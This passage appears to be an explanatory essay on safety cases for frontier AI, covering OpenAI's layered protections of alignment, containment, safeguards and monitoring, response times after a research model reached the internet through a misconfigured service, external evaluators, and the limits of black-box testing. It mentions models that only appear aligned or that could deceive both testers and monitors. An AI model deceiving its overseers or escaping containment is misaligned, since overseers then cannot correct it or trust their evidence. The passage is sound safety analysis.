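
On the same day, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about the risks of a system. The method comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where a failure can kill people. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. The company calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable. *Clear,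 Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies methods from safety engineering to AI and works through an example in which one hazard is a model that only appears aligned.

A safety case can rely on evidence that misalignment would have limited consequences instead of proving that a model is aligned. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described four layers of protection: alignment, containment, safeguards that block dangerous actions, and monitoring. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, explains that the emphasis changes with each stage. OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so during research it depends mainly on containment and monitoring. Alignment matters more once staff use a model outside containment, and a safety review must approve both the model and its safeguards before they do.

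Monitoring also shows how quickly people can respond when a test has missed something. In September, a research model gained limited internet access through a badly configured service. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Such figures are useful in a safety case because they help determine which failures people can contain, though the 35 seconds doesn't include the time needed to notice a problem.

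Outside evaluators can provide more evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire would independently assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Their work could reduce the risk that a developer overlooks its own mistakes, as the designers of many image defences did. However, the strength of a safety case that combines several kinds of evidence still depends on whether they would fail together. A model that could deceive both its testers and its monitors would weaken two parts of the case at once.

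### Three conclusions of different strength

The discovery of adversarial examples strongly supports the modest conclusion that scores on held-out examples do not certify alignment. If such scores cannot establish that a classifier will give the same answer to two pictures that look identical, they cannot establish the broader claim that a system will pursue the intended goal in every situation.

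A stronger conclusion is that no finite amount of black-box testing can certify alignment without further assumptions. This is true if certification means a guarantee for every situation, but proving it requires no experiments. For any finite list of tests that omits some possible inputs, a second system could give the same outputs on every test and misbehave on an omitted input. Someone who sees only the test outputs cannot tell the two systems apart. This was also true before 2013, but the experiments added evidence that ordinary training produces systems with such hidden failures, so engineers cannot dismiss them as purely theoretical.

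Test results can support conclusions about untested inputs only under further assumptions. If the test inputs and later inputs come from the same distribution, a sample can give an upper bound on the average failure rate. Randomized smoothing even gets a worst-case guarantee from random samples, but only because it adds random noise to the inputs. Nobody has found a comparable way to establish from a sample of a language model's behaviour that the model is aligned.

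The discovery of adversarial examples does not show that no method can ever certify alignment. The proofs for image classifiers and aircraft networks show that some worst-case guarantees are possible, though for much simpler properties than alignment, which nobody has yet specified formally. The failure of many image defences shows only that such guarantees are hard to obtain.
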